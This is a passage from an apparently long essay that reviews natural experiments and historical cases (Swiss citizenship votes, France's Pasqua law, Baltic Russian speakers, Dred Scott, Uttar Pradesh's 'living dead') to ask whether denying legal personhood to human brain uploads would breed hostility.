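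These experiments may also exaggerate the effects of rejection. Participants complete the questionnaire straight after an insult, when they are most annoyed, and some may guess what the researchers hope to find. The researchers usually explain the deception at the end of the session, and the participants lose no rights, whereas Joan would be refused again each time she tried to rent a flat or collect her pension.

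## Natural experiments with citizenship, votes and bans

Unlike experimenters, governments actually refuse people citizenship or ban their language from schools. Comparing the people a government accepts with those it refuses shows little, because the two groups usually differed to begin with. But occasionally a close vote or a cut-off date in a law creates a natural experiment, in which similar people are treated differently almost at random.

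### Swiss towns that voted on their neighbours

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities decided citizenship applications by secret ballot. Voters received a leaflet with a short résumé of each applicant, and anyone who won more than half the votes became Swiss. Those who lost kept their permanent residence permits and could apply again.

When the margin was only a few votes, the weather on polling day could decide the result. In *Naturalization fosters the long-term political integration of immigrants*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono (2015) therefore compared applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. The two groups were alike in age, education, country of origin and time spent in Switzerland. The researchers also had the leaflets, so they could adjust for almost everything voters knew about each applicant.

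The researchers traced and interviewed 768 former applicants between 2011 and 2014. Those who had become Swiss had been citizens for 13 years on average. The researchers combined four measures into a scale of political integration: whether people had voted in the last federal election, whether they thought people like them could influence the government, how well they answered two questions about Swiss politics, and whether they had done anything else political in the past year, such as joining a demonstration.

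Among applicants close to the 50 percent line, winning raised the score on this scale by about 0.15. But many losers applied again and succeeded, so winning raised the chance of being Swiss by only 28 percentage points. To estimate the effect of citizenship itself, the researchers divided one figure by the other:

effect of citizenship = 0.15 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.5

The scale has a standard deviation of 0.5, so citizenship raised political integration by about one standard deviation. A second method, which used everyone who won between 35 and 65 percent of the vote and adjusted for the leaflets, gave a slightly larger estimate, 0.61. Both estimates apply only to people who would have remained foreigners if they had lost once, roughly 30 percent of the applicants in these contests.

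Some of this gain was inevitable, because only citizens can vote in Swiss federal elections. But citizenship also roughly doubled political knowledge and made people more confident that they could influence the government. The new citizens' estimated turnout was 58 percent, compared with 52 percent among people who had been Swiss since birth. The effect on other political activity was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

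*Catalyst or Crown* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Pietrantuono, 2017), by the same team, found that citizenship also strongly improved social integration. A 2015 draft put the gain at about one standard deviation on a scale based on whether people planned to stay in Switzerland, said their group faced discrimination there, were active in a local club, and read Swiss newspapers or those of their home country. New citizens were 28 percentage points less likely to say that their group faced discrimination.

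None of these questions measured attachment to a minority. The newspaper question comes closest, but its scale runs from one country to the other, so someone who regularly read both Swiss and Turkish papers would score in the middle however Turkish they felt. The Swiss studies show that citizenship gave people more of a stake in the country, but not whether refusing it made anyone feel more Turkish or Yugoslav.

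### Whether losing made people bitter

A gap between applicants who won citizenship and those who were rejected could mean that citizenship helped the first group, that rejection hurt the second, or both. Only harm from rejection would make it dangerous to refuse personhood to uploads.

Hainmueller and colleagues measured how far people distrusted others in general, the local authorities and the courts, because such distrust might be a sign of lasting hurt in someone whose neighbours had voted against him. More than a decade later, those who became citizens and those who did not showed about the same distrust. The researchers conclude that the gap between the two groups comes mainly from accepted immigrants becoming more integrated.

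This is some of the best evidence against the idea that refusing a status creates enemies, because the refusal was real, public and close to random. But applicants who narrowly lost knew that nearly half the voters had supported them. They kept their homes, their jobs and the right to sue, and they could try again. The researchers reached only 46 percent of the applicants in these closer contests, and the survey could have missed people who took defeat so badly that they left Switzerland, although winners and losers were about equally likely to take part.

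The division above also assumes that losing the vote affects people only by leaving them without citizenship. If the vote itself hurt everyone who lost, including those who succeeded later, the calculation would count that harm as an effect of lacking citizenship and overstate the benefit of having it. The results on distrust make this less likely, as does another finding in *Catalyst or Crown*, that people gained more from citizenship if they received it earlier in their stay.

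### Shorter waits in Germany

Under a law of 1913, German citizenship depended on ancestry, but reforms in 1990 and 2000 made it much easier for immigrants to obtain. The 1990 reform allowed most adults to naturalise after 15 years in the country, or after eight if they were young and had attended a German school. The 2000 reform cut the usual wait for adults to eight years. These changes created arbitrary differences in how long immigrants had to wait. Two women who arrived aged 30, one in January 1985 and the other in January 1992, both became eligible in January 2000, after 15 and eight years respectively.

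Albarello and Boix (2026), in *From Naturalization to Nation*, used such differences to test how citizenship law affects national identity, which the Swiss studies had not measured. Immigrants who faced easier conditions came to identify more strongly with Germany, even while they were still waiting and could not yet have gained any practical benefit from a German passport. An upload might likewise care whether the law already treated her as a person and, if not, whether it set a date when it would.

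Albarello and Boix attribute the stronger attachment partly to fewer worries about discrimination. Cardozo Silva and Prömel (2025) support part of this account in *Feeling Equal before the Law?*, where they found that shorter waits reduced perceived discrimination in Germany. But this effect was mostly limited to men and to immigrants from Eastern Europe, whereas Albarello and Boix found a particularly strong effect on national identification among women. If women came to feel more German without feeling much less discriminated against, something else must explain much of the change.

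Work is one possibility. In *Does Citizenship Foster Economic and Social Integration?*, Gathmann and Monscheuer (2020) report that the reforms led to better jobs and later marriages, and that citizenship especially benefited immigrant women, many of whom had depended on their families. Albarello and Boix found that easier conditions led immigrants to speak more German and participate more in social and political life.

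Citizenship brings both practical advantages and recognition, so it is hard to tell which changes people's loyalties. According to VoxEU, permanent residents of Germany without citizenship can't vote in general elections or become civil servants, can lose their residence status if they stay abroad too long, and risk deportation if they commit a crime. Cardozo Silva and Prömel found that immigrants whose home countries had joined the European Union reported less discrimination than those from outside it. Their countries' membership gave them rights in Germany without making them German, so rights may affect how people feel even without formal recognition as members of the nation.

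Recognition seems to matter as well, but only where the majority takes it seriously. Simonsen (2017) compared 14 Western democracies and found that immigrants with citizenship felt a stronger sense of belonging than those without it only in countries whose people considered citizenship an important mark of membership. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a law recognising Joan as a person would do little for her sense of belonging if her neighbours didn't take the law seriously.

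Giving a minority a new status can also create conflict among its members, even if it improves their relations with everyone else. In 2000, Germany began giving citizenship at birth to many children of immigrants. In *Caught between Cultures* (2022), Gordon Dahl, Christina Felfe and colleagues compared girls born shortly before and after the change, and found that citizenship lowered the life satisfaction and self-esteem of immigrant girls, particularly Muslims. They attribute this to some parents restricting their daughters more because they feared losing them to German society.

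### A form to sign in France

A French law of 1993 comes closer to isolating the effect of recognition, because it changed how people became citizens but hardly changed what they gained. Previously, children born in France to two foreign parents became French automatically at 18 if they had lived there for five years since the age of 11. Under the new law, usually called the Pasqua law after the interior minister, they had to sign a declaration between the ages of 16 and 21 saying that they wanted to be French. Supporters hoped that making a deliberate choice would strengthen young people's sense of belonging.

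Baudin, Govind and Moriconi (2025), in *Migration policy backlash, identity and integration of second-generation migrants in France*, found that it did the opposite. They used a 2008 survey covering 3,724 people born in France between 1967 and 1980. The oldest had reached 18 before the law and the youngest after it. People with a French parent were French from birth and never had to sign anything, so they showed how attitudes would have differed between the age groups anyway:

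effect = (younger − older, among children of two foreigners) − (younger − older, among people with a French parent)

In the older group, 76 percent of the children of foreigners strongly agreed that they felt French, compared with 61 percent in the younger group. Part of this gap arose because migration to France had changed. About 70 percent of the older group had European origins, compared with 38 percent of the younger group. After matching people on their parents' origins and education, Baudin and colleagues estimated that the law made the younger group 8.7 percentage points less likely to feel French. It also made them 9.4 points less likely to think others saw them as French and 10.4 points more likely to report discrimination.

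The law barely changed who became a citizen. About 96 percent of both groups were French by 2008, and the younger group had not naturalised any later. A new government repealed the law in 1998 and gave citizenship to anyone who had missed out. Having to ask for citizenship seems to have been enough to make people feel less French. Joan might similarly feel less human if she had to sign a declaration that she wished to be regarded as human before the registrar would restore her identity.

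Baudin and colleagues tested whether young people were just reacting to growing hostility to immigrants by repeating the analysis with groups who had foreign roots but didn't have to sign. People with one French parent showed no such effect. Neither did people who were born in France to an Algerian parent and were French from birth under a special rule. The Algerian comparison is especially useful because those people would have faced much of the same racism. People who had moved to France as young children did feel somewhat less French, although the law didn't apply to them. Baudin and colleagues suggest the law's effect might have spread to them.

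The children of foreigners also grew somewhat closer to their parents' cultures. The law made them 7 to 11 points more likely to value religion, follow one or observe its practices. Those who had children were more likely to give them Arabic names and less likely to give them French ones. They also reported more conflict with their parents over religion when they were 18. But the evidence on minority identity is weak. Their chance of feeling that they belonged to their mother's country rose by 9.6 points and to their father's fell by 3.2, but neither change meets the usual standard of statistical significance.

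They registered and voted in French elections about as often as they would have otherwise. Among people who came of age after the repeal, the effects ran in the opposite direction but did not fully undo the damage. By a second survey in 2019, the effects on national identity and perceived discrimination had faded. The changes in religion and family life remained, perhaps because choices such as a son's name are harder to reverse than opinions about France.

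The study has weaknesses. The two groups were about 30 and 37 years old in 2008, and feeling French might change with age differently for the children of immigrants. The paper also gives two very different figures for how many people reported discrimination, so its claim that the law more than doubled the rate is unreliable. The drop in feeling French is more convincing, because the study had comparison groups and the drop reversed after the law was repealed.

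### Voting without citizenship

Citizenship bundles the vote with many other rights. Norway and Sweden separate the vote from the rest by letting foreigners vote in local elections after three years of residence. Local elections take place every four years, so a person who arrived three years and a month before one could vote in it, while a person who arrived two months later would have to wait for the next.

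Jeremy Ferwerda, Henning Finseraas and Johannes Bergh compared such people in Norway in *Voting Rights and Immigrant Incorporation* (2020). Those who got the vote early were more likely to vote in later elections, when both groups were eligible. The effect was strongest among immigrants from dictatorships and weak democracies, some of whom may never have voted in an election that could change anything.

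Sweden's rule is very similar to Norway's, but Mattias Engdahl, Karl-Oskar Lindgren and Olof Rosenqvist found little effect there in *The Role of Local Voting Rights for Foreign Citizens* (2020). The two countries are so alike that the difference is hard to explain. They may have admitted different groups of immigrants, or the Norwegian effect may be smaller than it appears. Early access to the vote evidently can make a difference, but it doesn't do so reliably.

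Another Swedish result suggests that membership matters more than the vote itself. In *Voting and Social Inclusion in Sweden* (2011), Pieter Bevelander and Ravi Pendakur studied turnout in the 2006 regional election, in which foreign residents could already vote. Immigrants who had become citizens were far more likely to vote than those who had not, even after the researchers tried to account for differences in who applies for citizenship. Some of the gap may still reflect those differences, because the study had no close referendum or cut-off date that would separate otherwise similar immigrants. But if citizenship did raise turnout, it did so among people who already had the right to vote in that election.

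These studies measured participation, not loyalty. An upload who could not vote would participate less, but might feel no less human. The people who waited longest in Norway and Sweden also knew they would be able to vote in four years. None of this evidence shows how people react to learning that they will never be able to vote.

### German Americans in two kinds of trouble

The studies described so far concern countries that gave or withheld membership. Governments and neighbours can also attack a minority's culture directly, as Americans did to German immigrants and their children around the First World War. The political economist Vasiliki Fouka studied two such episodes and found that the minority responded in opposite ways.

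Before the First World War, many elementary schools in the Midwest taught German. Several states banned it after the war, and the Supreme Court struck down such laws in 1923. In *Backlash* (2020), Fouka compared children of German parents who were at school during the bans in Ohio and Indiana with older children and with children in neighbouring states. As adults, the affected children were more likely to marry other German Americans and to give their own children distinctly German names. They were also less likely to volunteer for the US forces in the Second World War.

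A law meant to make children more American left them more attached to the minority and less willing to fight for the country. Of the results in this section, this is the closest to what people worry about with uploads. But volunteering is an ambiguous measure of loyalty, because a man might hesitate to fight against his grandparents' country without wishing America any harm. Fouka suggests that the bans backfired because parents made up for the lost lessons by working harder to pass on their culture.

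Her other study, *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?* (2019), looked at the wider hostility after the United States entered the First World War. Newspapers questioned the loyalty of German Americans, towns renamed streets, and in April 1918 a mob in Illinois lynched Robert Prager, a German immigrant. German immigrants responded by trying to look more American. They gave themselves and their children less German names, and the number who petitioned for citizenship more than doubled. These responses were stronger in states with more hostility.

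That study supports neither of the rejection models, at least if names and petitions reflect how people felt, which they may not. The government made German men who had not naturalised register as enemy aliens, so citizenship offered protection as well as belonging. Names can reveal identity when parents choose freely, but under threat they may show only what parents fear. A father who named his son William in 1918 might have felt as German as before and only wanted to keep the boy from being beaten at school.

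### The headscarf ban in French schools

In 2004, France banned pupils in state schools from wearing conspicuous religious symbols. The law covered large crosses and Jewish skullcaps too, but politicians had argued mainly about Muslim headscarves. Abdelgadir and Fouka studied its effects in *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West* (2020). They compared Muslim women young enough to have been at school under the ban with older Muslim women, and then compared both groups with non-Muslim women of similar ages.

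The ban made Muslim girls less likely to complete secondary school, and it affected their later work and family lives. The researchers conclude that it did so partly by making them feel more discriminated against. It also strengthened both their religious identity and their French identity. The rejection-identification model predicts the stronger religious identity, but the rejection-disidentification model predicts that their French identity would weaken.

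Perhaps these girls took the ban to mean that they could not be both fully Muslim and fully French, and many insisted that they were. The Asian American students at Stanford also tried harder to demonstrate the identity that somebody had questioned. An upload who heard that no machine could be human might similarly come to care more about being an upload and about being human.

The effect on schooling is disputed. In *Behind the Veil*, the economists Éric Maurin and Nicolás Navarrete studied a 1994 ministerial instruction that encouraged schools to ban headscarves, and found that Muslim girls' results improved afterwards. The instruction left more to individual schools than the 2004 ban did, and girls in the 1990s may have faced different pressures. But two restrictions on the same garment in the same country seem to have had opposite effects, so a single case is a poor basis for predicting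 the effects of a law about uploads.

### Whether the chance to blend in explains the difference

An obvious explanation for these mixed results is that some groups were easier for individuals to leave than others, and that people identify less with a minority they can leave, as in Ellemers's laboratory work. The German immigrants who changed their names fit this explanation well, since they were white and mostly Christian and could change a surname like Schmidt to Smith.

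But the children who lost their German lessons were also white and mostly Christian. They belonged to the same minority as the immigrants in the other study, in the same country and within a few years of the same war. A general ability to pass as other Americans therefore can't explain why the two groups reacted differently.

The explanation works better if it is narrowed to whether people can avoid the particular treatment by hiding who they are. Blending in helped against a hostile neighbour, because he had to notice that a family was German before he could harass them. It didn't help against the language ban, because families who wanted German lessons lost them whatever they called themselves, and those who had already given up German had little to lose.

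Apart from blending in, the two studies also differ in whom they measured and when. The study of the bans measured what children did after they had grown up and the danger had passed, while the other measured what immigrants, mostly adults, did while they were in danger. The study of the bans also estimates only what the bans added to the effect of wartime hostility, because German Americans in the neighbouring states had lived through that hostility too. Both results could be true of the same family in Ohio, which might have named a baby William in 1918 and sent his older sister to a German Sunday school two years later.

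The French citizenship law is a harder test, because crossing the boundary took only a signature. Nearly everyone signed, but they still felt less French, which suggests that a legally open boundary is not enough to keep people's loyalty. The effect was concentrated, though, among people whose families came from outside Europe. The son of a Portuguese builder could sign the form and be taken for French again, whereas the son of a Malian builder would still be asked where he was from. This supports the idea that blending in matters, as long as it means being accepted by other people and not only by the law.

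Even this comparison is not conclusive. Politicians at the time directed most of their hostility at African and Asian migrants, so the Malian's son may have found the law more insulting, however visible he was. The effect was also stronger among men and those with better-educated fathers. Better-educated families could probably blend in more easily, but Baudin and colleagues suggest that they reacted more because they followed the political debate and understood what the law implied.

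The headscarf ban fits the explanation only partly. A girl could comply by taking off her scarf at the school gate, but she would still have a Muslim name and, often, North African looks. If these kept her from blending in, that would explain a stronger religious identity but not a stronger French one, unless people who can't blend in sometimes demand acceptance as they are.

Switzerland provides a last test of whether people who can't blend in depend more on official recognition. If they do, citizenship should help them more. *Catalyst or Crown* reports larger social gains for more marginalised immigrants. In its 2015 draft, immigrants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia gained about a standard deviation, while those from elsewhere, mostly Germans, Austrians and Italians, gained almost nothing. People born abroad also gained far more than people born in Switzerland, who would have grown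 up speaking the local dialect. The political gains were about the same for every group, so being able to blend in may affect how much people need citizenship to feel at home, but not how much they need it to take part in politics.

No researcher has varied the chance to blend in while keeping everything else the same, and with only half a dozen cases, we can't separate its effect from those of the age of the people affected, the kind of law or the time that had passed. The chance to blend in explains more when it means the chance to avoid a specific treatment. An upload who passed as a biological human could escape a hostile neighbour, but not a law that required every upload to register.

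## Histories of people who lost a status they had held

The immigrants in the Swiss referendums were applying for a citizenship they had never had, whereas Joan would lose rights she had held since birth. This might make her angrier, because she would remember what she was missing. It might also keep her loyal, since her friends would be legal persons, most of her memories would be from when she was one, and she would want that status back. The research described so far can't settle which is likelier. The Ingrian Finns are the closest comparison, but they lost only an expectation of being accepted.

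A few groups have lost a status they held, or something close to it. Their histories lack the controls of an experiment, but they cover decades and show what people did outside a survey.

### Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and over the next decades hundreds of thousands of people moved there from other Soviet republics. When the three countries regained independence in 1991, Estonia and Latvia treated the annexation as illegal and automatically recognised only pre-annexation citizens and their descendants as citizens. The newcomers and their children had to apply for citizenship, and most of them had to learn a language they barely spoke to get it. Lithuania offered citizenship to everyone who lived there.

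People without citizenship could not vote in national elections, though they could still work, marry and sue. Whether they had lost anything was disputed. The two governments could argue that the newcomers had not lost citizenship because they had never held it. But the newcomers had been full citizens of the Soviet Union, and many had lived in the same town for 30 years when it dissolved.

The political scientist David Laitin studied Russian-speakers in Estonia, Latvia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan for his book *Identity in Formation* (1998), and later reviewed his predictions in *Exchange on David Laitin’s Identity in Formation* (Laitin, Kolstø and Mylonas, 2025). For the book, he collected the names that newspapers in the four countries used for them. Majority-language papers called them occupiers, colonists, migrants and non-citizens. The people themselves tried names such as "Slavs", "Soviets"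 and "minorities". The name that spread was "the Russian-speaking population", a term that hardly existed before 1989. It covered Russians, Ukrainians, Belarusians, Poles and Jews, who had belonged to separate official nationalities under Soviet rule but now faced the same language laws.

This looks like a group formed by shared treatment, as international students seem to be. But Laitin's evidence came from newspapers, and the Ukrainian scholar Volodymyr Kulyk objected that ordinary people, at least in Ukraine, did not describe themselves that way. Laitin accepts that the evidence for a lasting identity is mixed. In the book he had claimed only that the name was a label politicians could use to rally people. The refusal of citizenship doesn't fully explain the label either. The linguist Martin Ehala notes that immigrants of many ethnic origins had already shifted to speaking Russian in Soviet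 times.

Later surveys in Estonia found several identities instead of one. In a poll that the Jamestown Foundation's *Ethnic Russian Identity in Post-Soviet Space Not as Fixed as Moscow Thinks* describes, only 28 percent of ethnic Russians called themselves solely Russian. Another 68 percent chose a mixture, such as "Russian-speaking Estonian". A research team led by Veronika Kalmus, whose results Laitin reports, sorted the Russian-speaking minority into four groups:

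| Share | Description |
|---|---|
| 35 percent | Loyal to the Estonian state, but politically active in defence of minority rights |
| 26 percent | Proud of Russian culture and loyal to Estonian institutions, though nine in ten speak no Estonian |
| 21 percent | Apathetic and nostalgic for Soviet culture |
| 19 percent | Fully Estonian in identity |

The two largest groups, about three-fifths of the total, felt attached to the minority and loyal to the state. The apathetic group, a fifth of the total, is closer to the passive withdrawal that Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues expect of people who disidentify with a country. None of the four groups is defined by hostility to Estonians, although a survey about loyalty may miss people who don't want to answer honestly.

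Laitin had expected far more people to become Estonian. His model was a tipping game, in which each family's best choice depends on what the others choose. While nearly all Russian-speaking parents use Russian schools, a family loses little by doing the same. But as more children learn Estonian and compete for the better jobs, families still using Russian schools fall behind, until they too switch in a rush. Change in Estonia has instead been slow and steady, partly because the country joined the European Union in 2004 and ambitious young people who had gained citizenship could leave for jobs in other member states.

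*From immigrants to (non-)citizens* reports a survey that included 627 people in Latvia who had not received citizenship automatically. Of these, 41 percent had since naturalised, 23 percent were applying or planned to, and 36 percent had no plans to apply. The last group may include both people who resented having to ask and pensioners who doubted they could pass a language exam, so the figure is hard to interpret. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that non-citizens fell from almost 30 percent of the population in 1996 to 8.7 percent at the start of 2026. BB.LV's *In Latvia, there are over 162 thousand non-citizens* (2026) counts 162,682, about half of them in Riga. Deaths and emigration explain part of the fall, and since 2020 the children of two non-citizens have normally been Latvian citizens from birth.

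Families with one Russian and one Latvian parent shifted faster toward calling their children Latvian. They declared about 61 percent of their children Latvian in 1989 and about 88 percent by 1998. Parents may have done this to give their children an advantage, not because they felt differently, but the children still grew up with the label.

Neither country has had an uprising. The worst violence came in Tallinn in April 2007, when the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial and two nights of riots left one man dead. Laitin also compared Russians in Estonia with Russians in Russia, using the World Values Survey of 2010 to 2014, and found that those in Russia were 11 percent less likely to trust people of other nationalities. Being refused automatic citizenship had evidently not made Russians in Estonia more suspicious of outsiders than Russians in Russia were.

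War broke out in Ukraine, which had given all its residents citizenship in 1991, and Laitin failed to predict it. He attributes it partly to Kyiv's refusal to compromise on language and regional autonomy, and partly to Russia, which had rebuilt its army and encouraged Russian speakers in the east to rebel. In the Baltic states, Russia's signals had been too mixed for either side to risk a fight, and governments hoping to join the EU had to protect minorities. The chance of violence may therefore depend more on whether an outside power is willing to intervene than on citizenship. Uploads would have no such power behind them unless another country gave them rights and took up their cause.

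Russians in Lithuania, which did not make this refusal, do seem to be less of a distinct group than Russians in Latvia, as the rejection-identification model would predict. But the refusal may not fully explain the difference, because Russians made up less than a tenth of Lithuania's population in 1989, compared with roughly a third in the other two countries. Pål Kolstø points out in his reply to Laitin that a larger minority finds its culture easier to keep. The small number may also be why Lithuania was generous, since the newcomers could never have outvoted everyone else. A government might likewise refuse personhood to uploads if it worried that they could become a majority.

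### Free Black Americans and the Dred Scott decision

In March 1857, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* that no person of African descent, enslaved or free, was a citizen of the United States. The ruling covered nearly half a million free people. Like the Baltic governments, Chief Justice Roger Taney denied that he was taking anything away, arguing that Black people had not been citizens when the Constitution was adopted. According to Teaching American History's summary, the two dissenting justices replied that five states had allowed Black men to vote at the time, which made them citizens of those states and therefore of the country.

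So some free Black families had held a status that the highest court now said had never existed. In practice, they had been losing it for decades. Pennsylvania, for example, restricted the vote to White men in 1838. Black Philadelphians protested in a pamphlet, *Appeal of Forty Thousand Citizens*, written by the wealthy abolitionist Robert Purvis.

The title was typical of how activists named themselves. Many Black churches and schools founded around 1800 had "African" in their names. In 1816, a group of prominent White men founded the American Colonization Society to send free Black people to Africa, and the name "African" began to look like an argument for deporting them. In 1835, a national convention of Black leaders urged institutions to drop it. Many activists preferred to call themselves "colored Americans" or "colored citizens", although White opponents disputed that they were Americans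 or citizens. The Stanford students also asserted their nationality when an experimenter questioned it, but the activists did so for a generation.

The ruling divided the leaders. Four weeks after it, Purvis and another abolitionist, Charles Remond, presented resolutions to a meeting at a Philadelphia church. *Dred Scott Case*, which reprints the resolutions, describes them as typical of the reaction among free Black people. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Dred Scott*, Purvis held that the government had declared part of its people "disenfranchised and outlawed". The resolutions concluded that Black people owed the Constitution nothing but contempt. This is a clear example of disidentification from the nation. But Purvis and Remond belonged to a wing of the abolitionist movement that had denounced the Constitution as a slaveholders' document since the 1840s, so the ruling strengthened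 their case for a view they already held.

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and become the most famous Black speaker in the country, drew the opposite conclusion. In a speech in New York that May, quoted in Famous Trials' *Frederick Douglass, Lincoln, and Others React to the Dred Scott Decision*, he said that "my hopes were never brighter than now". He argued that such an open falsehood would wake the national conscience and that the Supreme Court was not the only power in the world. In private, the ruling drove him into depression, according to the historian David Blight, cited by the Equal Justice Initiative. A public insistence on belonging may hide much doubt, and in early 1861 Douglass was planning a trip to Haiti to see whether Black Americans should settle there. He cancelled it when the Civil War began.

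Martin Delany, a doctor, editor and abolitionist, had given up on the country before the Supreme Court ruled that Black people could not be citizens. He saw no point in staying without citizenship, as the journalist Farrell Evans explains in an account of the ruling's aftermath. The ruling strengthened a case Delany had made in a book of 1852, which called Black Americans "a nation within a nation" and urged them to leave. In 1854 he helped to organise a national emigration convention in Cleveland, and by the time of the ruling he had moved to Canada. His immediate grievance was the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which forced the federal government to help recapture people who had escaped slavery and put free Black people at risk of kidnapping. Some Black Americans had emigrated decades earlier. The shipowner Paul Cuffe took 38 people to Sierra Leone in 1815, and several thousand went to Haiti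 in the 1820s.

There is no reliable count of how many free Black people left the country because of Dred Scott. The census recorded about 434,000 free Black people in 1850 and 488,000 in 1860, so only a small minority can have emigrated. Those who stayed didn't necessarily all agree with Douglass, since moving to Canada or West Africa cost money and many had relatives who were still enslaved. There is no record of what most of them thought of the Constitution.

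Some did turn to violence. In May 1858 the White abolitionist John Brown held a secret convention in Chatham, the Canadian town where Delany lived, to plan an armed campaign against slavery. Most of those present, including Delany, were Black. The constitution they adopted refers to the Dred Scott decision in its opening lines. Yet only five Black men joined Brown's raid on the federal arsenal at Harpers Ferry the following year, and Brown had killed supporters of slavery in Kansas before the court ruled. Brown and his men were fighting slavery, which would have given them cause for violence whatever the court had said about citizenship.

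Few of these positions were permanent. Once the Union army accepted Black recruits, Douglass, Remond and Delany all helped to enlist them, and about 180,000 Black men served, most of them former slaves. Delany had argued for a separate nation for more than a decade, but he returned from an expedition to West Africa and accepted a commission as an army major in 1865. Three years later the Fourteenth Amendment reversed the ruling by making everyone born in the country and subject to its jurisdiction a citizen.

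### People recorded as dead in Uttar Pradesh

Lal Bihari, a young weaver in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, learned in the 1970s that he had been officially recorded as dead. He had gone to his birthplace to collect documents for a bank loan. Open Magazine's *The Living Dead* recounts that the village land officer, who had met him before, told him that Lal Bihari had died the previous year and added, "I don't know who you are." According to the land register, his fifth of an acre had passed to his cousins on 30 July 1976. Lal Bihari puts the bribe for the entry at 300 rupees.

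Of the three histories, this one is closest to a refusal of continuity. The officer said that the man in the register was somebody other than Lal Bihari and no longer existed, and the registrar would tell Joan much the same. The officer did not say that Lal Bihari belonged to an inferior group.

The fraud is common where land is scarce. The victim has usually moved away for work, and relatives pay an official to record the person as dead. The Taipei Times (2006) reports an estimate of 40,000 victims in the state, but officials have confirmed far fewer. When a court invited complaints in Lal Bihari's district, Azamgarh, 90 people came forward. The National Human Rights Commission's *Important Intervention* records that investigators found 29 of the complaints true and could not substantiate the other 61. By March 2007 the state government had counted 303 cases, including 181 it was still checking.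 Poor and illiterate people who live far from their village may never complain, so the true figure is unknown but probably lies between the government's count and the estimate of 40,000.

Legal death in Uttar Pradesh was also inconsistent across state records. *'Dead' return to fight for their rights* (Pradhan, 1999) describes a police constable who was listed as dead in the land register while he worked for the state, and who later drew a state pension for nine years. Joan could not count on such inconsistency, because modern registries are more likely to share their data.

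Lal Bihari was officially dead for about 18 years, and most of what he did in that time was meant to make an official write down that he was alive. He applied for a widow's pension for his wife, hoping to be refused because her husband was living. He kidnapped a young cousin so that the family would report him to the police, but they didn't, and after several days of taking the boy to the cinema he brought him home. In 1986 he threw leaflets onto the floor of the state assembly while shouting "make me alive". He stood for parliament against V. P. Singh, a future prime minister, and got about 1,600 votes. Local officials corrected the register in 1994.

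In 1980, on a politician's advice, he had added the word *mritak*, meaning "dead", to his name and founded the Mritak Sangh, or association of the dead. He told Singh (2012), in *Officially Dead*, that he did this to spite the government. Neighbours had been calling him a ghost in the street, so he adopted the insult as a title. For some time he was the association's only member. The German broadcaster DW later reported more than 20,000 members, but Open Magazine found no list of members and no regular meetings. People turned up for protests, elections or visiting journalists, and ten came to the demonstration that Pradhan reported.

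They wanted their old status back. The ten protesters wanted the state to investigate the fraud, punish those responsible and protect victims whom relatives had threatened. Lal Bihari told reporters that he had asked officials only to recognise him as a living person. No account of the association describes anyone who wanted separate laws for the dead or bore a grudge against the living as a group. They were angry at particular relatives and officials, and that anger could fade. One of Lal Bihari's cousins told Open Magazine, "We made a mistake. But we are one now," and Lal Bihari let his cousins keep the land after he regained it.

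He did keep the name "Mritak." Outlook India's *In UP's Azamgarh, 'Living Dead' Have A Long Legal Battle To Fight* reports that it appears on all his official papers, including his national identity card. Every year he holds a party for his rebirth, with a decorated cardboard cake that represents hollow officials. He adopted the identity as a tactic, but it became who he was, and he kept it after he no longer needed it. Similarly, an upload who won recognition as Joan might still think of herself as an upload, without wishing biological humans any harm.

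The association stayed weak, partly because each member could escape by winning his own case, and someone who had won had less reason to come to protests. This fits Ellemers's laboratory work. In 2021, Lal Bihari told the BBC's Chloe Hadjimatheou that he was too tired and poor to keep running the association and that nobody would take it over.

Others did not organise. Gulf News' *Life in the Land of the Living Dead* reports that one man preferred to remain officially dead because he feared his cousins would otherwise kill him. Lal Bihari told Hadjimatheou that some victims had killed themselves after years of failure. The record contains little about these people, and the same might be true of uploads who stayed silent or despaired.

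Paltan Yadav's case suggests that a family's rejection can do harm that restoring legal status can't undo. His brothers had him declared dead and, when he came home, beat him until his bones broke. Most of the villagers took their side. With Lal Bihari's help, he became legally alive again and recovered his land around 2000. But when Singh met him in 2012, he was living alone in a hut and wearing the saffron robes of a man who has renounced the world. He attended his family's funerals but not their weddings. His wife and children lived in another state because he did not think the village was safe for them.

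Lal Bihari later sued the state for 250 million rupees. In 2023 the High Court at Lucknow dismissed the suit and fined him for wasting its time. The judges held that the state had never declared him dead, because his relatives had made that claim, according to Outlook India's *Allahabad HC Rejects Lal Bihari 'Mritak' Plea Seeking Rs 25 Cr Compensation*. This was another case of an authority denying that it had taken away a status people had lost.

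His case was easier than Joan's in one important way, because nobody who met him could seriously doubt that he was alive. He needed only an honest official, whereas Joan's registrar could be honest and still think that the woman in the records had died.

### The limits of three chosen cases

This section would give more reason to worry about uploads if it used the Rohingya in place of the Indian landowners. Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law left most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, without citizenship, and Rohingya armed groups have since attacked the police and army. The law was only one of their grievances, since the Rohingya had also suffered massacres and expulsions. Three cases can show that losing a status need not turn people into enemies, but not how often it does.

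These histories also can't separate the effect of losing a status from the effect of lacking one. That would require comparing people who lost it with similar people who never had it. Latvia has both groups, since its older non-citizens once held Soviet citizenship, while some of the younger ones were born after 1991 and have never been citizens of any country. But the two groups also differ in age, schooling and command of Latvian, any of which could affect how they feel about the country.

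Finally, people in all three groups had some prospect of regaining their status. Russian speakers could sit an exam, Lal Bihari could hope for a new magistrate, and Douglass could hope for a new court or an amended constitution. By contrast, Delany had stopped hoping when he argued for a separate nation, and he changed course when the prospects improved. If hope kept most of these people asking for readmission, their histories are a poor guide to what uploads would do if they believed the law would never change.

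## When a shared identity turns into opposition

Douglass and Delany were both devoted to other Black Americans, but only Delany argued for leaving the country. In a survey of 30 ethnic groups in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, published in 1976, the psychologists Marilynn Brewer and Donald Campbell found that most groups thought best of themselves, but those with the highest opinion of themselves did not keep a greater distance from their neighbours. In the 1999 survey of African Americans, hostility towards Whites was associated with perceived prejudice, not with attachment to the minority. Attachment to other uploads would therefore not be enough to turn an upload against biological humans.

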